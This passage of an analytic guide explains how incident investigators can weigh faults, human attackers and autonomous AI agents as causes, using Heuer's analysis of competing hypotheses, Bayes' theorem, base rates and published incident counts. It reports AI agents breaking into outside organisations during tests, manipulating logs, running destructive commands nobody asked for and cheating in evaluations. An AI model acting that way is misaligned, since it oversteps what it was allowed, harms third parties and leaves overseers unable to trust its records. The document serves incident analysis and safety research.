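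An attacker could do the same at the prescription company by leaving traces of a failed cleanup script. A person could also make the intrusion look like a runaway agent's work, to avoid blame or to provoke a halt that would do more damage than the original attack. Agents may alter records too. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial guide to the July intrusion, lists "Manipulating Logs" among the agents' activities.

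Heuer suggests adding a column to the matrix to show how easily someone could have hidden or faked each item, and who would have had a reason to. In the invented incident, the third item would be hard to fake, because an attacker can't easily stop other people from claiming responsibility. The first two are only as trustworthy as the logs. If the intruder had administrator access to the server that stored them, the team should look for a copy elsewhere, such as the billing records of the company that rented out the virtual machines.

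It also helps to write down what investigators found rather than what they think it means. Suppose they find a file on one of the rented machines with instructions for an agent to break into the company. The team should list this as "we found a file containing instructions" rather than "a person instructed the agent", because someone may have planted the file.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose investigators would find such a file in 30 per cent of cases in which a person had directed an agent, but, if nobody planted files, in only 1 per cent of cases in which an agent had acted alone. The file would then be 30 times as probable if a person was responsible. Now suppose someone planted a file in another 9 per cent of the cases in which an agent had acted alone, to make it look as though a person was responsible. Investigators would then find a file in 10 per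 cent of those cases, and the ratio would fall from 30 to three. The file would still be useful evidence, but much weaker than it first appeared.

Heuer finds that analysts often either accept doubtful evidence completely or ignore it, when they should give it less weight. Analysts can also be too suspicious, since it is always possible to imagine that someone planted a piece of evidence. Heuer therefore says they should keep the possibility of deception open only until they have disproved it, or at least until they have searched systematically and found no sign of it.

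### Reporting the result

In the seventh step, the team reports how likely each hypothesis is and explains why it rejected the less likely ones. Heuer's reason is that the reader may need a fallback plan if the leading hypothesis turns out to be wrong. In the prescription company's case, the health ministry might prepare to halt the agents but also ask the company to change every leaked password, which would help against either a human attacker or an agent.

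In the eighth step, the team lists indicators, as ICD 203 also recommends. A ransom demand would point to a human attacker, though someone uninvolved could send a false one. The supplier's records might show that nobody had asked the agents to touch the database. Analysts who commit to such signs in advance will find them harder to explain away later.

### Adding base rates with Bayes' theorem

The matrix does not show how common each kind of cause was to begin with. Heuer knew that this matters, and *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* illustrates it with a problem of attribution. During the Vietnam War, a fighter jet fires on an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identifies such planes correctly 80 per cent of the time. But 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15 per cent are Cambodian.

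The jet was probably Vietnamese, despite the pilot's report. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets, but would also mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. Of the 29 jets that the pilot called Cambodian, only 12, or 41 per cent, would really be Cambodian. Many people wrongly conclude that there is an 80 per cent chance that the jet was Cambodian.

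Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this calculation. Each hypothesis begins with a prior probability, which is how probable it was before the new evidence. The analyst multiplies the prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Dividing each result by the total for all the hypotheses makes them add up to 1:

> P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ the total of the same product for every hypothesis

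For the Cambodian jet, this is (0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), which is again 41 per cent.

To apply the theorem to the prescription company, the team needs a prior for each kind of cause and a probability for each cell of the matrix. Heuer suggests the cell probabilities as an optional refinement of ACH. All the numbers in the next table are invented. Real priors would have to come from counts of past incidents. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the residual hypothesis at first.

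| | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probability of item 1 (varied commands) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of item 2 (leaked credentials) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of item 3 (no demand or claim) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| All four numbers multiplied | 0.00038 | 0.00850 | 0.00855 |
| **Probability after the evidence** | **2%** | **49%** | **49%** |
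| Probability if the priors had been equal | 0.1% | 15% | 85% |

None of the probabilities is zero, because even surprising evidence usually has some innocent explanation. For example, a fault could involve leaked credentials if the company never changed the password and its own scripts still used it.

The evidence almost rules out a fault, even though a fault began with an 80 per cent chance. It also favours autonomous AI over a human attacker. The first item is three times as probable under autonomous AI as under a human attacker, the second is equally probable under both, and the third is 1.9 times as probable under autonomous AI. Together they are 5.7 times as probable under autonomous AI (3 × 1 × 1.9). But a human attacker was about 5.7 times as probable as autonomous AI before the evidence (0.17 ÷ 0.03), so the two are now about equally probable.

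With equal priors, the same evidence would make autonomous AI 85 per cent likely. Under ICD 203, analysts would call that "very likely", while 49 per cent is a "roughly even chance". The ACH matrix also put autonomous AI first. Because the matrix has no separate place for priors, a team that relied on it could report autonomous AI as the leading explanation when the chances were roughly even.

The 49 per cent for a human attacker includes people who used an agent and people who did not. Suppose that 30 per cent of human attackers use agents, and that the first item has a probability of 0.60 when they do and 0.03 when they do not. The average is then about 0.20, as in the table. After all three items, the probability is about 44 per cent that a person used an agent and 5 per cent that a person worked without one. An AI agent therefore very likely carried out the intrusion, with a probability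 of about 93 per cent, but the chance that someone told it to is nearly even. The team could tell the official both findings, and the second would explain why the team needed the agent's instructions so urgently.

Leaving out a hypothesis can also change the result substantially. Suppose the team adds an unannounced security test to its list, with a prior of 1 per cent, and reduces the other priors slightly. Testers might well send varied commands, use leaked passwords and make no demands, so suppose the evidence is as probable under this hypothesis as under autonomous AI. The probability of a security test then rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. A phone call to the company's security manager might confirm or rule out a test, but the team would have no reason to call if it had not considered the hypothesis.

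### When pieces of evidence depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the items are independent under each hypothesis. That is, if the team knew the cause, learning about one item would not change the probability of another. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, assume this when they calculate the correct answer to a test problem for analysts. Their problem is about an imaginary region, and they found no sign that the analysts thought its clues were related. The assumption will often be wrong in a real incident.

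The team risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it lists the firewall's record of the short-lived machines as one item and an automatic alert based on that record as another. If it then multiplies by the first item's probabilities again for the alert, the chance of autonomous AI rises from 49 to 75 per cent, although the team has learned nothing new. Heuer warns that several related reports may be worth no more than one. Double counting also affects the matrix, because each copy adds another inconsistency to the same column.

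Items from the same source can also all be false at once. If an intruder rewrote the server's logs, both the varied commands and the leaked credentials could be fabricated. The team should then treat the two items as a single piece of evidence and estimate the probability of finding those logs on the server under each hypothesis, including the chance that someone forged them.

Even genuine evidence from separate sources may not be independent. A person who can run thousands of commands from short-lived machines may be more likely than other attackers to work for a government, and so less likely to send a ransom note. Suppose the chance of a day's silence from such attackers is 80 per cent instead of 50. The chance of a human attacker then rises to 60 per cent, and that of autonomous AI falls to 38 per cent. The table's even split depends on the first and third items being independent, which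 few investigators would accept without checking.

### Is it fair to criticise ACH for ignoring priors?

Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH gives analysts no guidance on how to revise their prior beliefs and may therefore lead them to neglect base rates. They point out that counting inconsistencies sometimes gives a different answer from Bayes' theorem, for example when the priors are far from equal. They also object that ACH discounts supporting evidence and does not explain when an item counts as "inconsistent". The prescription company's matrix has both problems. The first item is marked "consistent" for both a human attacker and autonomous AI, so the matrix does not show that it is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

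Analysts can add the base rate to an ACH matrix, since Heuer defines evidence broadly enough to include it, but it would get the same kind of mark as everything else. If the team added "most incidents are faults" as a row and marked it inconsistent with the other two hypotheses, a fault and a human attacker would each have two inconsistencies and autonomous AI would have one. Autonomous AI would still rank first, because one mark can't show that a fault was almost 27 times as common.

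The better defence is that ACH is meant to widen analysts' thinking, not to compute probabilities. Heuer tells them, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." In his 2007 talk, he describes ACH and similar techniques as tools for ordinary analysts, who have no training in statistics and often no interest in it. He says that going with the first answer that fits the evidence is quick and usually works, but offers no protection against surprise. He also reports that many CIA analysts liked to use ACH to understand why they disagreed with colleagues. At the prescription company, two analysts arguing about rogue AI might use it and find that they disagreed only about what a day's silence meant.

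This defence is convincing for the early steps. Bayes' theorem can't help with a hypothesis that nobody has listed, and engineers who are used to faults may not think of an autonomous agent. But Heuer also tells analysts to treat the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies as probably the most likely, and to report how likely each hypothesis is, so an official will reasonably take the resulting order as a statement about probability. Widening the list can also distort the team's judgement, because, as Heuer notes, working out a scenario in detail makes it easier to imagine and so makes it seem more probable. A team that has spent an afternoon describing how an agent might have escaped should take particular care to check its conclusion against the base rate.

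The team can combine the two methods by using the matrix to find the hypotheses and the most useful evidence, then replacing the marks with rough probabilities and adding priors. The answer will still be uncertain, particularly because autonomous AI is a new kind of cause and nobody can be sure how common it is. If the priors for autonomous AI and a human attacker were both 10 per cent, the evidence in the table would make autonomous AI 84 per cent likely. If they were 0.1 per cent and 19.9 per cent, the same evidence would make it about 3 per cent likely. Two analysts could therefore agree about every log entry and still give the official opposite advice, because they disagreed about how often AI agents cause such incidents.

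## How often each cause occurs: what incident counts show

Nobody publishes a single table of what causes serious computer incidents, so an analyst who needs a prior has to build one from several sources. Regulators count outages, AI companies count banned accounts and test runs, and news monitors count stories. The analyst has to convert any of these counts before using it as a prior.

### Faults and attacks

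Phone and internet networks have one of the longest official records of incident causes. Operators in the EU must report significant incidents to national regulators, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the totals. In *Telecom Security Incidents 2021*, ENISA counted 168 incidents. System failures caused 59 per cent of them, human errors 23 per cent and malicious actions 8 per cent, up from 4 per cent the year before. Natural events such as storms caused most of the rest. Responders usually know when there has been a storm, so an analyst can exclude incidents with natural causes. Attacks account for about 9 per cent of the remaining incidents in 2021 and 4 per cent in 2020.

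These figures are much more useful for attributing an outage than a data theft. Operators mostly report incidents in which many customers lose service, so the figures include few cases of spies reading messages without interrupting service. ENISA also has no category for autonomous agents, so if an agent deleted a routing table, the operator would probably report a system failure. The figures also predate the widespread use of AI agents, so they help compare how often faults and human attackers cause incidents, but they don't show how often autonomous AI does.

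### Human attackers who use AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so 832 is not the total number of bans. It also can't be converted into a share of all attacks, because nobody knows how many took place that year, with or without AI.

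Most of these account holders would not have caused an incident that looked like an agent's work. Guru and colleagues found that 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, which they could then have used by hand. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a network, and those 54 are far more relevant than the others to an official facing an agent-like intrusion.

The number of accounts involved can also differ from the number of incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. This could be counted as one account, one operation or 200 incidents. Other criminals in the same report stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks, so the account behind an attack may belong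 to someone innocent. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so counting them would not show how common such attacks are.

### Autonomous AI in tests

Only tests provide both a count of incidents caused by autonomous AI and a clear total to compare it with. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own security tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 4 per 100,000, Claude broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the six runs hit the same organisation.

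The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a rate about 1,900 times higher in its *Incident Report*. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the two organisations tested and counted. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access, and mistakes in some of its prompts led agents to think the task had no legitimate solution. It also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The choice of model also mattered. Of the ten runs AISI counted, nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it ran 43 times, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times. The other five models made no such attempts in 44 runs. The ten runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

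The classification is also open to dispute. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the definitions used here, the cause was autonomous AI, because nobody directed Claude to attack real companies. An analyst who classed all six runs as faults would instead get a rate of zero for autonomous AI from the same 141,006 runs.

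### OpenAI's growing count

OpenAI's incident count grew quickly as the company investigated further. In late July 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. These involved four accounts connected with the Hugging Face intrusion and a few from other tests. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a further batch in mid-September. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

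OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations may cover minor events as well as break-ins. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) connects the notices with a broad review of what OpenAI's models had been doing, which could turn up both, so the number of notices does not show how many organisations agents broke into. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the July intrusion as the most severe the company has found.

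There is no sound total to divide the 100 notices by, either. AiNews reports that OpenAI had a system reviewing tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work, but nothing suggests that the notices came from those records. The Hugging Face intrusion, for one, came from a security test.

A looser definition of "incident" produces a much larger count. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and most episodes had caused no known real-world harm. A news report of "tens of thousands of incidents" and a company's report of "three incidents" may therefore describe the same kind of behaviour, counted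 using different thresholds.

### Autonomous AI in everyday use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 cases, including 18 from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so companies that publish more appear more often. METR had also found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its tests but listed only the most interesting.

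*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving agents from 2022 to early September 2026. More than half describe vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, which almost never harmed anyone. The rest include 110 attacks or attempted attacks, of which 92 led to real harm, and 92 failures with no adversary, of which 87 did.

Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from the registry that an incident involving an agent is about equally likely to have an attacker behind it or not, because the registry samples what people disclose. A single website supplied so many records that removing them raised the share of cases with real harm from 24 to 31 per cent in their main group of records. The failures without an adversary also mix two of the causes that matter for a halt. In some, agents ran destructive commands that nobody requested,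 while others are closer to ordinary malfunctions, including those of physical machines. The registry still gives investigators a reason not to treat autonomous AI as a negligible possibility once they know that an agent was involved.

Other researchers count complaints on social media. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that identified 698 incidents in 183,420 posts over six months. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319. The Loss of Control Observatory, which monitors users' posts on X, found more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds*. Unlike laboratory tests, these counts cover everyday use, but they rise when more people use agents or post about them. Most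 of the behaviour would also never lead anyone to consider a halt.

### From a rate per run to a share of incidents

An official wants to know how many incidents like the present one have each cause. An analyst can't work this out from the rate at which agents misbehave per run, even if that rate is known exactly. The analyst also needs the number of runs, the chance that an agent's misbehaviour would look like this incident, and comparable figures for faults and human attackers.

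Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a year, and 4 in 100,000 go wrong in the way that Anthropic's did, which makes 40 events a year. The company also has 500 faults and 10 human intrusions a year. One morning its main customer database is unavailable. All the figures in this table are invented except the borrowed rate of 4 per 100,000.

| | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
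|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| Proportion that make the database unavailable | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Database outages a year | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| **Share of database outages** | **91%** | **7%** | **2%** |

If the company's agents carried out ten million runs instead, and the rate per run stayed the same, autonomous AI would cause 10 of the 64 database outages a year, or 16 per cent. The rate of 4 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a prior of 2 per cent, 16 per cent or almost any other figure, depending on how heavily the company uses agents.

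Anthropic's rate would also be a poor choice for most companies, because it comes from tests in which the agent's task was to break into something and some of the usual safeguards were switched off. A company whose agents answer customers' emails might see far fewer break-ins per run, but more wrongly deleted files.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the group of past incidents that the analyst compares with the present one. In the invented company, the class was "database outages at this company". If it had been "all incidents at this company", the 40 agent events would have made up 7 per cent of the total. It could also have been "database outages at all companies", but most of those companies may use no agents.

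A narrower class of incidents is more relevant but contains fewer cases. Suppose the company's investigators also find an administrator login that no employee can explain. If such a login accompanies 1 of the 50 outages from faults, 3 of the 4 from human attackers and the only one from an agent, the shares become 20 per cent for faults, 60 per cent for human attackers and 20 per cent for agents. These figures are much more useful than the original ones, but they are based on only five incidents, and reclassifying one would change a share by 20 percentage points.

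The team must also avoid using the same clue twice. If it takes its starting probability from outages with unexplained logins, it can't then treat the login as new evidence in Bayes' theorem. It is usually safer to choose a class of incidents the team could have named before the investigation began, such as "outages of this service since we started using agents", and to use the clues only in the calculation.

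Counts of different things cannot show which cause is more common. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, while Anthropic's study covered 832 accounts belonging to human attackers. Comparing these figures is meaningless because one counts organisations and the other counts accounts, and because one concerns a company's agents and the other a different company's customers. The apparent ranking also depends on which accounts are included. Human attackers appear about eight times as common if all 832 accounts are counted, but autonomous AI appears about twice as common if only the 54 accounts that used Claude inside a network are counted.

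### Cases that nobody noticed

People notice most outages, but an agent can break into a system without disrupting it. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, although the earliest incidents dated from April. A survey of victims in June would have missed both intrusions.

Whether to correct incident counts for undetected cases depends on how the present incident came to light. A city-wide power cut should be compared with other power cuts, which people also noticed, so undetected intrusions elsewhere do not matter much. If a new monitoring system has flagged odd traffic, older counts are a poor guide, because earlier incidents of that kind would have gone unseen. AISI found its agents' activity only because a security alert picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Without that alert,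 AISI might have recorded the same runs as ordinary tests.

Wrong labels are a problem in both situations. Investigators who never considered an agent may have recorded its actions as faults or the work of unknown intruders. Public reports can rarely correct these labels because, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, they omit sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Transluce, a US nonprofit, looks for traces of agents on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* includes two reports from October 2026 in which both the model and its operator are unknown, so nobody can yet attribute them to either autonomous AI or a human attacker.

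### Cases that appear several times

News coverage has the opposite effect. The OECD's monitor, which automatically sorts news stories into incidents, listed the July intrusion in four entries. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and two others are dated 28 July and 6 August. A fourth, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combines the intrusion with incidents at Meta and Anthropic. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, treats the intrusion as one incident with 12 reports.

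An analyst counting OECD entries could therefore count the intrusion four times. Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records. Removing duplicates does not remove the effect of publicity, because a dramatic case leads journalists, companies and users to look for others and describe them in the same terms. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Its three incidents were real, but nobody searched as thoroughly for human intruders that month, so the published record shifted towards incidents involving agents.

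### Setting a prior for something that has not happened yet

In early 2026, most organisations had never identified an autonomous AI as the cause of a serious incident. OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion, quoted by CyberScoop, describes it as "the first known case" of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. But assigning a prior probability of zero to the hypothesis that an autonomous AI was responsible would have been a serious error, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence, however strong, can raise a probability of zero.

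Laplace's rule of succession gives a small number instead. If an organisation has investigated *n* incidents and *s* of them had a particular cause, the probability that the next one has it is:

> (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the analyst considers every rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally probable before seeing any cases. It adds one imaginary incident with the cause and one without it. A company with 200 investigated incidents, none of them due to autonomous AI, would start from a probability of 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5 per cent.

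Dividing 3 by the number of incidents gives a rough upper limit on the true share, here 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 per cent. If the true share were that high, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases in 200 incidents. The company can therefore be fairly sure that the share was below 1.5 per cent, provided its investigators would have recognised an agent's work.

The rule's main weakness here is its assumption that past and future incidents are alike. If the company introduced agents last year and has had 20 incidents since, the 180 before that are no guide to how often its agents cause incidents. Using only the 20 gives 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5 per cent, nine times the earlier figure.

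With so few cases, the estimate also depends heavily on how many imaginary incidents are added. A common alternative is to add half an incident of each kind instead of a whole one, which gives 2.4 per cent for the same company. Adding one imaginary incident for each of the three causes gives 4.3 per cent. None of these choices can be proved right mathematically, so an analyst should try more than one and report how much the estimate changes.

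### How July 2026 should have changed the prior

In January 2026, an analyst might have wanted a prior probability that autonomous AI was behind a serious incident on the research network of an AI laboratory or testing institute. If the analyst knew of 50 such incidents, an invented number, and only ROME's cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba was a case of autonomous AI, Laplace's rule would give 2 ÷ 52, or about 4 per cent.

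Suppose that by August the analyst had learned of ten more incidents. Autonomous AI caused five of them: OpenAI's intrusion, the three that Anthropic found and the one at AISI. The other five, invented for this example, were faults or human intrusions. Weighting all 60 incidents equally raises the prior to 7 ÷ 62, or 11 per cent. Using only the latest ten gives a prior of 6 ÷ 12, or 50 per cent.

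There is a good case for giving more weight to the recent incidents, because the agents of mid-2026 could do things that earlier ones could not. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the July intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Unsuspected agents may also have caused some of the older incidents attributed to faults. But a prior of 50 per cent is probably too high, because the laboratories had just spent weeks looking for misbehaving agents. A prior between 10 and 40 per cent would have been reasonable in August, and OpenAI's notices in September were a reason to move up within that range.

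The prior for a power company should have risen much less, because none of the incidents in these counts involved a power cut or the loss of a phone network. Events in July did widen the range of possible culprits, since a company that uses no agents can still be the target of someone else's. Mills reported that this had happened to an Australian government website by late September. A power company that had never considered this possibility should have added someone else's agent to its list, with a probability of perhaps 1 per cent.

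### Starting ranges for three settings

The ranges below are judgments for late 2026, not measurements. Each applies to a serious incident whose cause is unknown, before the team has looked at the evidence. The three figures a team chooses from a row must add up to 100 per cent.

| Setting and type of incident | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory: unexplained activity on its research network | 40–75% | 10–30% | 10–40% |
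| Company running agents: failed service or lost data | 70–93% | 5–20% | 1–10% |
| Power or phone network: large outage | 88–97% | 3–10% | 0.1–2% |

The range for autonomous AI at an AI laboratory is wide because nearly all the evidence is recent and much of it comes from searches that were looking for agents. A laboratory that runs many security tests with internet access should start near the top of the range, and one whose agents cannot reach outside networks should start near the bottom.

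For a company running agents, most incidents will still be ordinary faults. The registry lists about as many failures without an adversary as attacks, which suggests that autonomous AI is not extremely rare as a cause of incidents involving agents. But many of a company's incidents do not involve agents. The top of the range suits a company whose agents can delete data or change permissions without approval.

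ENISA's figures support the range for human attackers on phone networks. They are only a rough guide to power networks, whose operators should use their own records where they can. A war or a public threat would justify a much higher figure for human attackers. The range for autonomous AI is low because none of the counts includes an outage caused by autonomous AI, but the upper end allows for the fact that ENISA has no category for agents and that the technology has changed quickly.

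Even the middle row's range is wide enough to change the answer for the invented prescription company. If the team keeps its 17 per cent prior for a human attacker, the evidence raises the probability of autonomous AI to 24 per cent from a prior of 1 per cent, or to 76 per cent from a prior of 10 per cent.

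## Experiments testing analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have taught ACH for decades, but researchers have rarely tested whether it works. Most of the controlled experiments found that it did not make judgments more accurate, and some found that it made people's probabilities less consistent. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterward so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging them across analysts, helped much more.

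The experiments measured four things:

- *Accuracy* is how close a judgment comes to the right answer. Real investigations rarely supply one, so researchers usually invent a problem for which Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities.
- *Coherence* is whether a person's probabilities fit together. An analyst who gives a fault 30 per cent, a human attacker 50 and autonomous AI 60 has a total of 140, so at least one figure is too high.
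- *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.
- *Order effects* occur when the same evidence leads to different conclusions depending on which item comes first. An investigator who hears about a stolen password at the start may end up surer of a human attacker than one who hears about it last.

### An explosion with three possible causes

In April 1989 a gun turret exploded on the battleship USS Iowa. The US Navy considered three causes: an operator's mistake (a crew member rammed the powder bags in too hard), a technical accident (friction produced a spark) or a deliberate act (the gun captain planted an incendiary device). Nobody has conclusively established which it was.

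In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) used the case to test ACH on 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the three causes. Twelve, chosen at random, took a tutorial on ACH and then filled in a matrix as they read. The other 12 read without a matrix and rated the evidence at the end. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the experiment in a journal under the same title.

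The experiment measured whether people who already favoured a cause rated the next batch of evidence as more supportive of it. It could not measure accuracy, because the true cause is unknown. A correlation of 0 would mean that people had no tendency to rate evidence this way. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who had never worked as analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, a statistically significant difference. Among those who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which is not significant.

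In 984 ratings of evidence that clearly pointed one way, participants reversed its meaning only 14 times. More often, they scored an item that supported their favoured hypothesis higher than a comparable item that supported a rival hypothesis. This is harder for a colleague to catch, because each rating looks defensible on its own.

The result for inexperienced people is the best evidence in favour of ACH, and it matters for AI incidents because the engineers on duty are rarely trained analysts. But it comes from seven people who used ACH and five who did not, and the researchers had not recruited them for that comparison. ACH also did not overcome first impressions. The researchers had arranged the batches so that the early evidence favoured the ramming error and the deliberate act, while the evidence as a whole favoured friction. After all 60 items, both groups still gave the ramming error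 the most points on average, though the participants may have disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence was.

### Fifty analysts and a problem with a known answer

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports an experiment with 50 UK intelligence analysts who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH as part of their normal training and then had to use it on a problem. The others took the course afterwards and could approach the problem however they liked.

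The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the region's population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts had 12 clues about the man and knew what percentage of each tribe fitted each clue. For example, he was under 40, as were 90 per cent of the Conda but only 10 per cent of the Acanda. Combining the clues with the sizes of the tribes gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

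The tribes' sizes serve as base rates and strongly affect the answer. An analyst who combined all 12 clues perfectly but treated the tribes as equally common would judge the Acanda most likely, at 36 per cent.

Dhami and colleagues studied what the same analysts wrote while solving the problem, so the two papers describe one experiment. The table combines their results.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
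|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between clues' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on a few items | 60% | 4% |

Both groups did badly. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average, and choosing a tribe at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The difference in error between the groups could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that ACH improves accuracy.

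The analysts' probabilities added up to nearly 100 per cent when they separately judged whether the man came from one of the two friendly tribes or one of the two hostile ones, but to far more than 100 per cent when they judged each of the four tribes. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people assign more total probability to a possibility when it is split into parts. An incident team that divides "human attacker" into criminals, spies and insiders should expect the same problem.

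ACH helped analysts recognise which clues were useful. But the ACH users who were best at this were no more accurate than other ACH users, whereas among analysts who didn't use ACH, those who recognised the useful clues also gave more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH makes people think carefully about each row of the matrix, but then has them combine the rows with a crude count that wastes what they learned.

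Few ACH users considered the sizes of the tribes, which is the most worrying result for attribution. In the example of the invented prescription company, the same omission raised the estimated probability of autonomous AI from 49 to 85 per cent.

### Doubtful sources and repeated clues

The tribe problem supplied exact percentages, and the analysts knew that the captured man had told the truth. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used a task closer to real intelligence work in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases of graffiti, each by either a gang member or a street artist. In each case, one explanation was "likely" or "highly likely" according to a background check, and two informants made claims. Each informant had a reliability rating, such as "completely reliable" or "cannot be judged".

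These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers first asked each participant what probability they attached to each of these phrases. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what that person should have concluded from those probabilities. Participants agreed with their own calculated answer about which explanation was more probable about 65 per cent of the time, whether or not they used ACH. Those who used ACH still gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

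Both groups were also too cautious. Their corrected probabilities were an average of 13 points away from 50%, when their own readings of the evidence justified 33 points. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, so a consistent person would have given the same figure to opposite explanations in each pair. The two figures differed by an average of 22 points for ACH users and 18 for the others, a gap of borderline statistical significance.

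ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim that was as likely to be false as true should not have affected the matrix, but it had about 30 per cent of the effect of a completely reliable one. Three such claims could therefore almost cancel a reliable one. In an AI incident, three anonymous posts blaming a rogue agent might count for almost as much as the hosting company's records. The experiment did not test whether people without ACH make the same mistake.

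Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other experiments. Whitesmith (2019) tested 46 participants, including seven intelligence analysts, and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked people for probabilities before and after they used ACH, and the probabilities given afterwards were less coherent. ACH users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. Incident teams may make the same mistake when a firewall record and an automatic alert describe the same traffic, even if the overlap is obvious.

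The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a UK university a problem that showed whether they relied only on supporting evidence or also considered contrary evidence. Most people who saw ACH's layout, with hypotheses across the top, relied only on supporting evidence, as did most who read plain text. When the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top, most people also considered the contrary evidence. A team could easily swap the rows and columns of its matrix, but the finding comes from one problem and needs repeating.

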